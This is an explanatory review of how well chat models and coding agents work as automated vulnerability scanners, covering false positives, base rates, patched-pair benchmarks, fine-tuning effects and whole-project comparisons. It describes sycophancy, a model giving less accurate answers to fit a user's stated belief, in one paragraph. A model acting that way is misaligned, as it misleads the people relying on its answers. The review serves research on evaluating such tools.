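# Reliability of instruction-tuned language models as automated vulnerability scanners

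## What is a correct finding when a chat model scans code?

A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches other programs for security flaws. For decades, scanners followed rules written by people. In the last few years, developers and security teams have also asked large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check source code for anything an attacker could abuse. Staff at one AI company used a single model to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). But the models also report flaws that do not exist and real flaws that nobody could exploit, and someone has to spend time checking each report, or *finding*. A scanner's apparent reliability depends on which findings count as correct, and researchers,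 vendors and software maintainers use different criteria.

### One flaw and its repair

MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a web page on which customers search their own stored items by name. The program behind the page pastes the words a customer typed into a command written in SQL, the language of most databases. The programmer intends the command to show only items that belong to that customer and have that name. Quotation marks tell the database where the name starts and stops, so a customer who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. By adding a condition that is always true, the customer can make the page list everybody's items.

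One repair MITRE recommends is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's words separately. The database then treats the words only as a name to look up, whatever characters they contain. Such a repair may change only a line or two. Researchers test scanners on before-and-after versions of code, called *patched pairs*, because the two versions look almost the same but only the first has the flaw.

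Pasting text into a command is poor practice anywhere, but it is a vulnerability on this page because strangers can type into the search box and the site is supposed to keep customers' records apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and most of them mention an attacker who could exploit the weakness or a security policy that the weakness could break. One definition is far broader and covers any mistake that makes software behave in an unintended way, which would make every bug a vulnerability. Under the narrower definitions, deciding whether a flaw is a vulnerability requires a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the software must protect. The answer often also depends on the *deployment context*, which includes the software's configuration, its callers,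 its users and the defences around it.

### Rules and language models

A rule-based static analyser examines code without running it. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes the usual method of static application security testing (SAST). The tool marks where untrusted input enters, follows the data through the program, and raises an alert if the data reaches a sensitive operation without passing a cleaning step. On the search page, it would trace a path from the search box to the database command. This method works on very large programs and catches common mistakes predictably, but it can usually establish only that a cleaning step exists, not that the step works. In OpenAI's example, a program checks a web address against a list of permitted sites and then decodes it, which can turn an address that passed the check into one that would have failed. Rules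 also raise false alerts, which the security lab at GitHub, the code-hosting company, traces to patterns that a human auditor recognises at once but that are hard to write down as a rule.

A language model has no such rulebook. Its developers trained it to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing and code, and it produces a verdict on a function the same way, about a word at a time. Variable names, comments and the apparent purpose of the code can all influence the result. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both offer such scanners, compare the process to how a security researcher reads code. The output is also partly random, so two runs on the same code can produce different verdicts. OpenAI presents its model-based scanner as a complement to static analysers, which still offer broad and repeatable coverage.

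In the simplest setup, the model receives one function and labels it vulnerable or safe, sometimes naming the type of flaw. These labels are easy to score against an answer key, but the function alone may not contain enough information to determine the right one. For example, a function that pastes text into a database command is harmless if every caller passes fixed text, but the model doesn't see the callers. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) abandons yes-or-no scoring for this reason.

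Models also review proposed edits to shared projects. Tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit pass each edit to a model that looks for bugs and security problems. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that these tools also pass along the contributor's title and description, so the verdict depends on that text as well as the code.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches a whole project, opens files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. OpenAI's scanner copies the project into an isolated container, runs tests there and attaches the output to its findings. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) advises teams to have the agent build a *proof of concept*, a test or small program that triggers the reported flaw. A working proof of concept is strong evidence that the flaw exists. Anthropic notes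 that failure to build one does not prove that the flaw is absent, since the agent may simply have been unable to trigger it.

### How a language model becomes a chat model

After its first training, a model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *instruction tuning*, developers collect many requests, each paired with a good response written by a person or another model, and train the model further on these examples until a helpful response becomes the likely continuation of a request. The examples convey content, format and manner, including how long an answer should be and when to decline.

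*Preference training* usually comes next. People, or models that imitate their judgments, compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict those choices and then adjust the chat model until its answers score well. Other versions train the chat model directly on the compared answers. Preference training is useful because judges can recognise a good answer without having to write or define one, but they sometimes prefer a wrong answer, and the training then rewards it.

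*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to give a less accurate answer because it fits what the user believes or seems to want. For example, a model may name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but agree with a user who insists it is Sydney. Shahriar and colleagues use the word only when the user has stated a belief outright. They distinguish it from framing effects, in which the wording of the task changes the answer even though nobody has expressed an opinion.

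### How a finding can fail

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, sort findings into nine classes, only one of which is a confirmed, exploitable flaw. (Their company builds two of the models they tested, and they argue for specialised models of that kind.) The other eight classes cover a few distinct failures, and the customer search page can illustrate most of them.

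A reported flaw may not exist. For example, a scanner may report injection in a page that already uses a parameterised query, or misunderstand the result of its own test. Dahiya and colleagues put artefacts of the test setup in a separate class. Anthropic describes one such artefact, in which an agent downloaded an older version of a library than the one in production and reported a flaw that came from the old version.

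A scanner can also report a real bug that no attacker can trigger. For example, the code may paste text into a command, but the only text it ever receives is a fixed word from elsewhere in the program. Security engineers say that such a flaw is not *reachable*. Dahiya and colleagues use the term "theoretical" for findings that have no realistic route to exploitation.

Sometimes the reported behaviour is intended. A database administrator's console is meant to run whatever SQL the administrator types. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lists such cases. For example, a server can send text with control codes that move the cursor or change colours in the user's terminal, and the policy describes this as curl working as designed.

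In other cases the attack needs access that the attacker would not have, or that would make the attack pointless. Anthropic again uses injection as its example. An injection flaw is critical if an anonymous visitor can trigger it, but not an issue if the text comes from a configuration file that only an administrator can edit. curl's policy excludes attacks that rely on tricking a user into running a specially written curl command, because an attacker with that much influence could have the user run something worse. *not a security issue* (2026) describes how an AI-assisted scanner applied this rule. The scanner found that a very long list of form fields could exhaust curl's stack, and it built a 150,000-line file that crashed curl this way. It then filed the result as an ordinary bug, because the user would have had to run curl with settings that the attacker supplied.

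A finding can also be a duplicate. If twelve pages use one faulty search function, a scanner may report twelve flaws even though one repair would remove them all. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to count findings by cause. A missing protection that would cover the whole site is one finding, but the same check missing from two pages counts as two if each page needs its own repair.

Dahiya and colleagues use two further classes for accurate observations that carry no risk. curl's policy also lists examples of these, such as small memory leaks, which the maintainers fix as bugs.

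Only the existence of the flaw is purely a question about the code, and even that can depend on which version of a library is in use. Reachability depends on the callers. Intent and access depend on what the software's owners promise and whom they trust. A scanner that is given only source code has to guess at both.

### Where studies draw the line around "false positive"

In its plainest sense, a *false positive* is a finding that describes no real security flaw. Dahiya and colleagues observe that organisations often use the term for everything in the preceding list. In their own taxonomy, they reserve it for findings without real security relevance, but in their results they apply it to any reported flaw that matches nothing on the list of known flaws and that exploitation cannot confirm. They also do not count a true positive when a model flags a vulnerable function but names the wrong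 type of flaw.

*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) concerns *triage*, which means deciding which findings are real, which matter and which to fix first. In that paper, a false positive is a recommendation to treat a flaw as more urgent than the reference answer does, so the flaw itself can be real.

Patched pairs bring a different ambiguity, because the test counts the repaired half as safe when "repaired" means only that one particular flaw is gone. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports 14 cases in which a model flagged repaired code with sound reasoning, for example because it had identified some other concern. These cases were rare, but a score based on labels alone counts them as errors.

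Definitions of a correct finding differ most between those that require proof that a flaw is exploitable and those that require the code's developers to accept it. Anthropic describes a team whose scan of a large project had a false positive rate of 40%. The findings were reproducible, and proofs of concept showed that the flaws were exploitable, but the developers dismissed them because the project's threat model did not cover them. A benchmark that requires only a working exploit would have scored the same findings as correct.

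That 40% also has a different denominator from the figure in most benchmarks. In a scan of a whole project, nobody can count the safe items that the scanner didn't flag, so "false positive rate" can only sensibly mean the share of *findings* that are false. In a test on single functions, it means the share of *safe functions* that the model flags. A scanner with a 40% rate can be useful under one definition and hopeless under the other.

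### Recall, precision and the base rate

*VulDeePecker* (2018), an early vulnerability detector based on deep learning, sets out the standard measures. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable samples that the scanner flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe samples that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are real. The *base rate*, which is a property of the code rather than the scanner, is the share of examined code that is vulnerable.

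Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, so that the base rate is 1%. The scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%. It flags 9 of the 10 vulnerable functions. It also flags 40% of the 990 safe ones, which is 396. The developers receive 405 findings, 9 of them real, and precision is about 2%. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

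The same scanner looks respectable on a balanced test of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, where it returns 450 true findings and 200 false ones, a precision of 69%. Only the share of vulnerable functions has changed. Ignoring that share is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000 for systems that detect network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. In the earlier example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 40% to about 0.9%, with recall unchanged, for half of the findings to be real.

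How many false positives are tolerable depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. *RealVuln* (2026) argues for giving recall far more weight than precision in high-risk settings, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. By that reasoning, a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% rate. The argument is sound if someone reads the findings, but at a base rate of 1%, the first tool produces about 34 findings for each real flaw it catches and the second about 21. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* measures this burden as the average number of findings a reviewer must examine to confirm one known flaw.

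### Threshold and discrimination

A false positive rate of 40% can have two quite different causes. The model may be poor at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Or it may tell them apart fairly well and say "vulnerable" on slight evidence, which is to say that it has a low *flagging threshold*. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two separately. It assumes that each case presents some amount of evidence and that the observer says yes once the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in real cases and in the others, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. With H for recall, F for the false positive rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

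d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the scanner leans toward flagging code. The scanner in the example has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.5. If its developers change only the threshold, the results for the 1,000 functions are as follows.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Real flaws found | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (as above) | 90% | 40% | 9 of 10 | 396 | 2% |
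| Middle | 78% | 22% | 8 of 10 | 219 | 3% |
| High | 21% | 1% | 2 of 10 | 10 | 18% |

The strict setting removes nearly all the false findings but also most of the real ones. Only better discrimination improves both columns at once. The table is idealised because its formulas assume the evidence is equally spread in both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal spread in every condition.

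Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give evidence from tasks unrelated to code that sensitivity and criterion can move independently in language models. On a test of when to use a software tool, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. The researchers then shifted the criterion in four models through further training, without a significant change in sensitivity. Cacioli argues that a model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better design, while one whose confidence is merely misplaced needs recalibration. A scanner that gives scores can also be useful without a reliable threshold. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) uses a model's scores only to decide which functions to examine first, and leaves confirmation to later steps.

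Accuracy on a balanced test does not show which kind of error a model tends to make. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), most models scored between 49% and 53% on vulnerability detection, where guessing scores 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored in this range by flagging nearly everything, and GPT-4.1-mini by calling nearly everything safe. Some common measures even favor models that flag too much. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that on a test with 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 repaired versions, a scanner that flags every function has perfect recall and 50% precision, despite a false positive rate of 100%. Scoring each pair as a unit removes this advantage. One such score takes the share of pairs in which the model judges both functions correctly and subtracts the share in which it gets both wrong. A scanner that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores zero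 on average.

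## Can the models tell vulnerable code from its repaired version?

A model can do well on many tests just by recognising the kind of code in which flaws are common. Code that builds database commands from a visitor's text is vulnerable more often than code that formats a date. If the safe half of a test consists of code like the date formatter, a model that has learned only this association will score well. This shortcut does not work on patched pairs, because the repaired search page still accepts a customer's words and queries a database. A model that reacts to those features will flag both versions.

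Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, kept only pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that share at least 80% of their text. Typical repairs in such pairs change the size of a memory buffer, correct a data type or add a check. A model can label both versions correctly, label both vulnerable, label both safe, or swap the two labels. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right in a quarter of pairs.

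### Early results

In 2023, the best chat models already had trouble with repaired code. Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023). Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, contains 228 code samples. The researchers wrote 48 by hand, as three pairs of vulnerable and patched code for each of eight common types of flaw, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by altering code in superficial ways. Their prompts named a type of flaw and asked whether the code had it, so a different flaw in the code could not justify a false alarm.

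All eight models had high false positive rates and flagged repaired code as still vulnerable. Even when a model gave the right label, its explanation was often wrong. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could produce wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Renaming a variable does not fix a vulnerability, so these models were evidently relying on cues that have little to do with the flaw.

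Ding and colleagues built a much larger dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from real projects and 5,480 patched pairs. They used it to check results on an older dataset, BigVul. After training on BigVul, StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68% on that dataset. The same model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised the score only to 18%.

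The retrained StarCoder2 got both versions right in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88%. This is the opposite of the error in SecLLMHolmes, probably because PrimeVul's training data has about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one. When the researchers gave vulnerable examples more weight in training, a smaller model, UniXcoder, called both versions vulnerable in 18% to 26% of pairs, up from 12%. It still missed roughly 90% of vulnerable functions with its false positive rate capped at 0.5%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than guessing on pairs.

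### Frontier models in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. Dahiya and colleagues tested six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 150 C, Java and Python functions from a public test set called VulnLLM-R. Judging by the reported counts, 78 functions were vulnerable and 72 were safe. The safe functions are not necessarily repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, so this may be an easier test than PrimeVul's pairs. It is stricter in another way, because a model had to name the exact type of flaw to get credit for finding it.

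The last two columns of the table give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published rates. These values are approximate because this scoring rule lowers recall.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 85.3% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 77.8% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 73.2% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
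| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 69.9% | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 68.0% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 74.4% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 90.4% | 2.3 | 0.1 |

All of these models can usefully distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones. Much of the difference in their false positive rates comes from their thresholds for flagging a function. Sonnet 4.6 flags nearly three times as many safe functions as Codex 5.3, but its discrimination (d′) is only modestly lower, and it finds more of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5.4 has a nearly neutral threshold but the weakest discrimination of the group.

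The sample is small. Sonnet produced 31 false positives on 72 safe functions, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 55%. Even Codex's 15% rate would be a heavy burden in practice, because if 1% of functions were vulnerable, only about one in twenty of its findings would be real.

Results on C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, were much worse than the averages. Four of the six general-purpose models had a recall of at least 95% on C code but a precision of at most 58%. If half of the C functions were vulnerable, these models must have flagged roughly 70% or more of the safe ones. Dahiya and colleagues attribute this to ordinary features of C, such as pointer arithmetic and buffer operations, which appear in safe and vulnerable code alike. Every model in the test flagged some of the same safe functions.

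SuperIntel, the company that ran the test, also made the model with the best results in the table, Defense-LLM. It trained the model from an open one with 80 billion parameters and taught it to answer "safe" when uncertain. Defense-LLM's lead in d′ suggests that it is better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code, as well as more cautious about flagging code. But a vendor's comparison on 150 functions is weak evidence for SuperIntel's conclusion that security needs specialised models. The company also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, then in private preview, but its requests were repeatedly refused on cybersecurity grounds.

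Two other comparisons help only a little. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested a range of models on code fragments from SVEN, a small dataset that experts labelled by hand. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B was more precise than smaller general-purpose models but had only moderate recall, so its main weakness on this test was missing flaws. However, *SecCodePRM* also presents its own detector, which ranked first. *Calibration Without Comprehension*, which tests models on the Linux kernel, presents no competing product, but the newest OpenAI model it covers is GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025.

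### What further training changes

More training might help a model that can't recognize a repair. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, here functions labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". Many research groups build vulnerability detectors this way.

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined what models learn from fine-tuning. They collected about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions and made two datasets, one with repaired versions added and one with unrelated safe functions added. They fine-tuned five open models on each dataset. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

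Models trained on unrelated safe functions had F1 scores of 78% to 84% when the test also used unrelated functions, and they flagged 22% to 30% of the safe code. When tested on repaired functions, they flagged 94% to 95% of them as vulnerable. Their F1 on that test was still about 73%, almost exactly what a scanner would get by flagging everything. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap", in which models learn what vulnerable code tends to look like without learning what makes it vulnerable.

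The 94% is hard to interpret. The two datasets share their vulnerable functions, so recall should have been about the same on both tests, but Qwen3-8B's recall rose from 84% to 97% on the test with repaired code. This could happen if the researchers split the two datasets separately, because the test with repaired code would then include many vulnerable functions that the model was trained on. In that case, some of the false alarms would come from near-copies of code that the model had memorised as vulnerable.

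The results for models trained and tested on pairs avoid this problem but are also poor. These models flagged 46% to 68% of repaired functions. Their accuracy was 56% to 58%, about the same as the 57% they would have scored by flagging every function.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the models to write out their reasoning before answering, using sample explanations from a more advanced model that had the correct label and the developers' notes on the repair. The share of repaired functions that Llama 3.1-8B flagged fell from 94% to 65%, but the share of vulnerable functions it flagged also fell, from 97% to 69%, so most of the change came from flagging fewer functions of either kind. Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes such as new names and extra spaces, which cut F1 by 4 to 7 points in the models that gave only a label and mostly by about a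 point or less in those that reasoned. Their explanations still often got the order in which code runs wrong or described library functions as doing things they don't do.

The size of the repair had some influence on performance. Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs without written reasoning, had an F1 of 50% when the two versions were almost identical and 63% when they differed most. Huang and colleagues are cautious about this result because the correlation across individual pairs was below 0.1 for every model, and small edits are also harder for humans to judge.

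In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, fine-tuning also failed to produce a good detector. The paper's test set has 834 samples from the Linux kernel, in 417 pairs of vulnerable code and its patched version, and two reviewers checked them by hand. Fine-tuning three base models on each of five public datasets gave 15 detectors. The best scored 50.4%, slightly below CodeLlama's 52.1% without fine-tuning.

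Fine-tuning changed how often the models flagged code as vulnerable, sometimes drastically. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1-8B flagged about a third of both vulnerable and repaired kernel code. After training on the VDISC dataset, it flagged 90% of the vulnerable samples from before 2025 and correctly cleared only 7% of the repaired ones. After training on PrimeVul, it flagged 1% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 98% of the repaired ones. Its accuracy stayed just under 50% both times.

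*Calibration Without Comprehension* concludes that each base model has a stable leaning toward "vulnerable" or "safe", which fine-tuning mostly fails to correct. The Llama results fit that conclusion poorly, because the choice of training data reversed the leaning. They fit much better with the paper's other claim, that fine-tuning moves the threshold for calling code vulnerable without changing the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Two of the other comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 12% to between 40% and 50%, mainly because the model had declined to answer most questions before fine-tuning and the test scored a non-answer as wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper lists a model with 7 billion parameters before fine-tuning and one with 32 billion after it, so the difference cannot be attributed to training alone.

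A shift in the threshold can carry over to another programming language. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on artificial C and C++ programs, then tested it on 2,740 Java samples, 1,325 of them safe.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Recall on Java | False positive rate on Java | F1 |
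|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 76% | 65% |
| About 3,100 C/C++ samples | 95% | 87% | 69% |
| About 70,700 C/C++ samples, two passes | 100% | 100% | 68% |

F1 alone would have shown a slight improvement while the model came to flag everything. The pattern was similar for Python code, where the false positive rate rose from 70% to 86% after the smaller round of training. Llama 3.1-8B had little room to get worse, since it flagged 99% of the safe Java samples before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards.

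Fine-tuning on C and C++ programs lowered Qwen3-8B's threshold for reporting even flaws that those programs did not contain, such as insecure cookies. Before fine-tuning, the model flagged 8% of the Java samples with insecure cookies and none of the safe samples in that category. Afterwards, it flagged 97% of the insecure samples and 81% of the safe ones.

Chen and colleagues think the model memorised surface features of vulnerable C and C++ code, such as function names, and then reacted to similar features in Java. To test this, they gave the fine-tuned model the Java code as a syntax tree, a nested outline of the code's grammar that breaks up familiar text patterns. The false positive rate fell from 87% to 58%, recall from 95% to 72%, and d′ from about 0.5 to 0.4. The form of the code therefore affects the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that removing surface patterns helps a model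 tell vulnerable code from safe code, because the change mostly made the model flag less code of both kinds.

### Wrong labels and copied test data

Some of the errors counted against the models are errors in the datasets' labels. Most large datasets are built automatically from commits that repaired a security flaw, where a *commit* is a recorded set of edits to a project. The process labels every function the commit changed as vulnerable before the edit and safe after it. But a repair often changes functions that were not flawed. If a programmer fixes a buffer overflow by giving a function an extra parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls it has to change too, and the process labels the old versions of all of them vulnerable.

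In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) report that two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Only 39% of those from BigVul were actually vulnerable, compared with 47% from Devign and 65% from DiverseVul. Ding and colleagues found that 24% were vulnerable in a smaller check of Devign, so experts also disagree about what counts as a vulnerable function. The two researchers in the larger check agreed on 82% of the labels before discussing them.

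PrimeVul uses stricter rules. It labels a function as vulnerable if it was the only function the security commit changed, or if the description in a public vulnerability database identifies it. In samples of 50, Ding and colleagues found that 86% of labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct.

Wrong labels especially distort scores on patched pairs. If the original function never had the flaw, both versions are safe, and a model that correctly clears both is marked wrong on the pair. The dataset of Huang and colleagues includes functions from DiverseVul and from CVEfixes, another automatic collection in which only about half of the "vulnerable" labels are right. Their models' 56% to 58% accuracy on pairs therefore understates what the models could achieve with correct labels. Bad labels cannot fully explain the poor results, though, because models scored just as close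 to chance on the kernel samples that reviewers checked by hand.

Overlap between training and test data makes models look better than they are. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes were exact copies of functions in the training data. A subtler problem with random splits is that a model can train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable one.

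In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found that leaking 20% of the test data into a model's training set raised its F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and that larger leaks raised it further, almost linearly. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine common mistakes in method, including leaked data. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems identified in them.

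Leaks seem to have made no difference in *Calibration Without Comprehension*. About 60% of the older kernel flaws also appear in at least one of the training datasets, but the models did no better on those flaws than on others. This is probably because the datasets often attached the flaw to a different function, or gave the models only safe versions of the code. Evertz and colleagues leaked the exact test examples, so their result is a better guide to what happens when a model has seen the same code before. That is hard to rule out for commercial models because their makers publish little about the training data.

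### Functions without their callers

Even a correct label may depend on code that calls the function but isn't shown to the model. Risse and colleagues describe a function in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero.

In all 151 functions that they confirmed as vulnerable, the flaw could be identified only with information from outside the function. For roughly half, this was how another function behaved, and for most of the rest, it was what callers could pass in. Yet in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed, the model is given only the function to label.

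They attribute the good scores in those papers to accidental clues in the datasets. They trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word appeared in a function, with no information about how the code fitted together, and it performed about as well as the best published detectors. A high score on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a model understands vulnerabilities.

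Missing context does not excuse every error behind the low scores on patched pairs. Suppose that the repair to the TensorFlow function adds a line that rejects zero. The original function doesn't show whether a zero could ever reach it, but the repaired version shows that the division is now safe. A model that still reports a division by zero in the repaired version has misread the code. If it reports a different flaw, the error might be excusable because the callers are missing and almost any function misbehaves when it receives the wrong input.

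Asking about one named type of flaw mostly rules out that explanation, and *Calibration Without Comprehension* included such a test. In it, CodeLlama, which had the best overall score of any model in the study, correctly cleared only 11% of the repaired kernel samples from before 2025 and 21% of the later ones.

These models still did poorly when given more context. The kernel samples include relevant definitions and, when a flaw involves several functions, those functions too. On the older flaws, models without fine-tuning averaged 46% on samples with several functions or files and 44% on the rest. These were mostly small models that had to answer immediately and could not look anything up, so their results are weak evidence of how a stronger model working as an agent would perform.

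Results also vary because "safe code" means something different in each benchmark. It can be a repaired function, an unrelated one or an artificial example, and the languages, prompts and scoring rules also differ. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 25% of the repaired C and C++ functions in the study by Huang and colleagues, which let it reason before answering, and 76% of the safe Java samples in the study by Chen and colleagues, which required an immediate verdict. Neither figure can safely be taken as the model's false positive rate on other code.

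## How many reported flaws are real when whole projects are scanned?

An agent that can open any file in a project has access to the callers that tests on single functions leave out, so missing context is less likely to explain a false alarm. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so researchers cannot measure what share of them a scanner found. They can still check whether each finding is real, which gives the scanner's precision. Many instead report the *false discovery rate*, the share of findings that are false.

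Two researchers spent more than 150 hours judging 385 warnings from real projects, or at least 23 minutes per warning. They often had to follow data through several files and learn what a project's own functions do.

### Eleven scanners on the same projects

The two researchers were on a team that compared scanners on whole projects. The team released its results in January 2026 and later added newer models. The expanded version covers eleven tools, including two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four rule-based analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer).

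The other five are research systems that give a language model a narrow job inside a fixed procedure. In IRIS, the model labels the functions in a Java project that bring in untrusted data and those that are dangerous to call with it, and CodeQL then traces the paths between them. In RepoAudit, the model describes the paths that data can take through C code, and fixed logic determines whether a path is a flaw. KNighter uses a model to write rules for a static analyser. LLMDFA follows data through Java programs, and INFERROI looks for files and connections that a Java program opens but never closes.

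The team first ran the tools on projects with 265 known flaws of eight types. Of the 155 flaws in Java projects, Claude Code found 82% and Codex 64%, while no rule-based analyser found more than 15%. With GPT-5.4, INFERROI found 66% of the 50 resource leaks, IRIS found 31% of the other 105 flaws, and LLMDFA found only one. In the January version, which tested only research systems and rule-based analysers, the research systems found 21% of the C and C++ flaws and about a third of those in Java.

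The agents did even better when the team gave them a list of the projects' own functions for allocating and releasing memory. Large C projects often have such functions, and a scanner that doesn't recognise them will miss memory leaks. With the list, Codex found 90% of the known leaks and Claude Code found 96%.

On the Java projects, 99 of Codex's 192 warnings (52%) matched a known flaw, as did 127 of Claude Code's 382 (33%). The true precision of both is probably higher, since some of the other warnings may describe real flaws that nobody had recorded.

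The team then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including the Linux kernel's sound and network code, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. They searched each for a single type of flaw. The table shows the average number of warnings per project and the share that were false.

| Tool | Warnings per C/C++ project | False | Warnings per Java project | False |
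|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2.4 | 9% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.0 | 74% | 5.1 | 82% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 50 | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 30 | 96% | – | – |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 22 | 79% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 356 | 96% |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 1.7 | 100% |
| CodeQL | 753 | 86% | 6.7 | 77% |
| Semgrep | 4.4 | 100% | 27 | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 38 | 86% | – | – |
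| SpotBugs | – | – | 67 | 86% |

Across all 24 projects, 35 of Codex's 44 warnings were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. A lower flagging threshold alone does not seem to explain Claude Code's false findings. It could explain why Claude Code found more of the known Java flaws, but it should also have produced more real findings on the new projects, where Claude Code had slightly fewer than Codex. The numbers are small, and the team ran each tool only once.

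The labels may also be biased. The expanded version has 6,442 sampled warnings, too many to check by hand, so the team had Codex label them as real or false, including its own. The researchers then checked 621 of those labels and agreed with 94%. They checked up to five "real" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project. Codex never had more than six warnings on a project, so the check should have covered nearly all the labels for its own warnings. Bias toward its own warnings therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 20% and 79% false findings.

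The design of the scanner mattered at least as much as the model inside it. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4, yet 95% of RepoAudit's findings on C and C++ code were false, compared with 9% of Codex's. Newer models helped only some of the research systems. Switching IRIS from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 lowered its false discovery rate from 98% to 79%, but INFERROI's stayed at 96%.

The team suggests that Codex was more precise because it investigated each finding more thoroughly, using about 32 tool calls per warning to Claude Code's 21. This ratio is weak evidence, since Codex made far fewer tool calls in total (1,415 against 2,702) and its ratio is higher only because it reported far fewer warnings. The team's reading of the session logs is more informative. They found that Claude Code often reported a suspicious place in the code before confirming that data could reach it.

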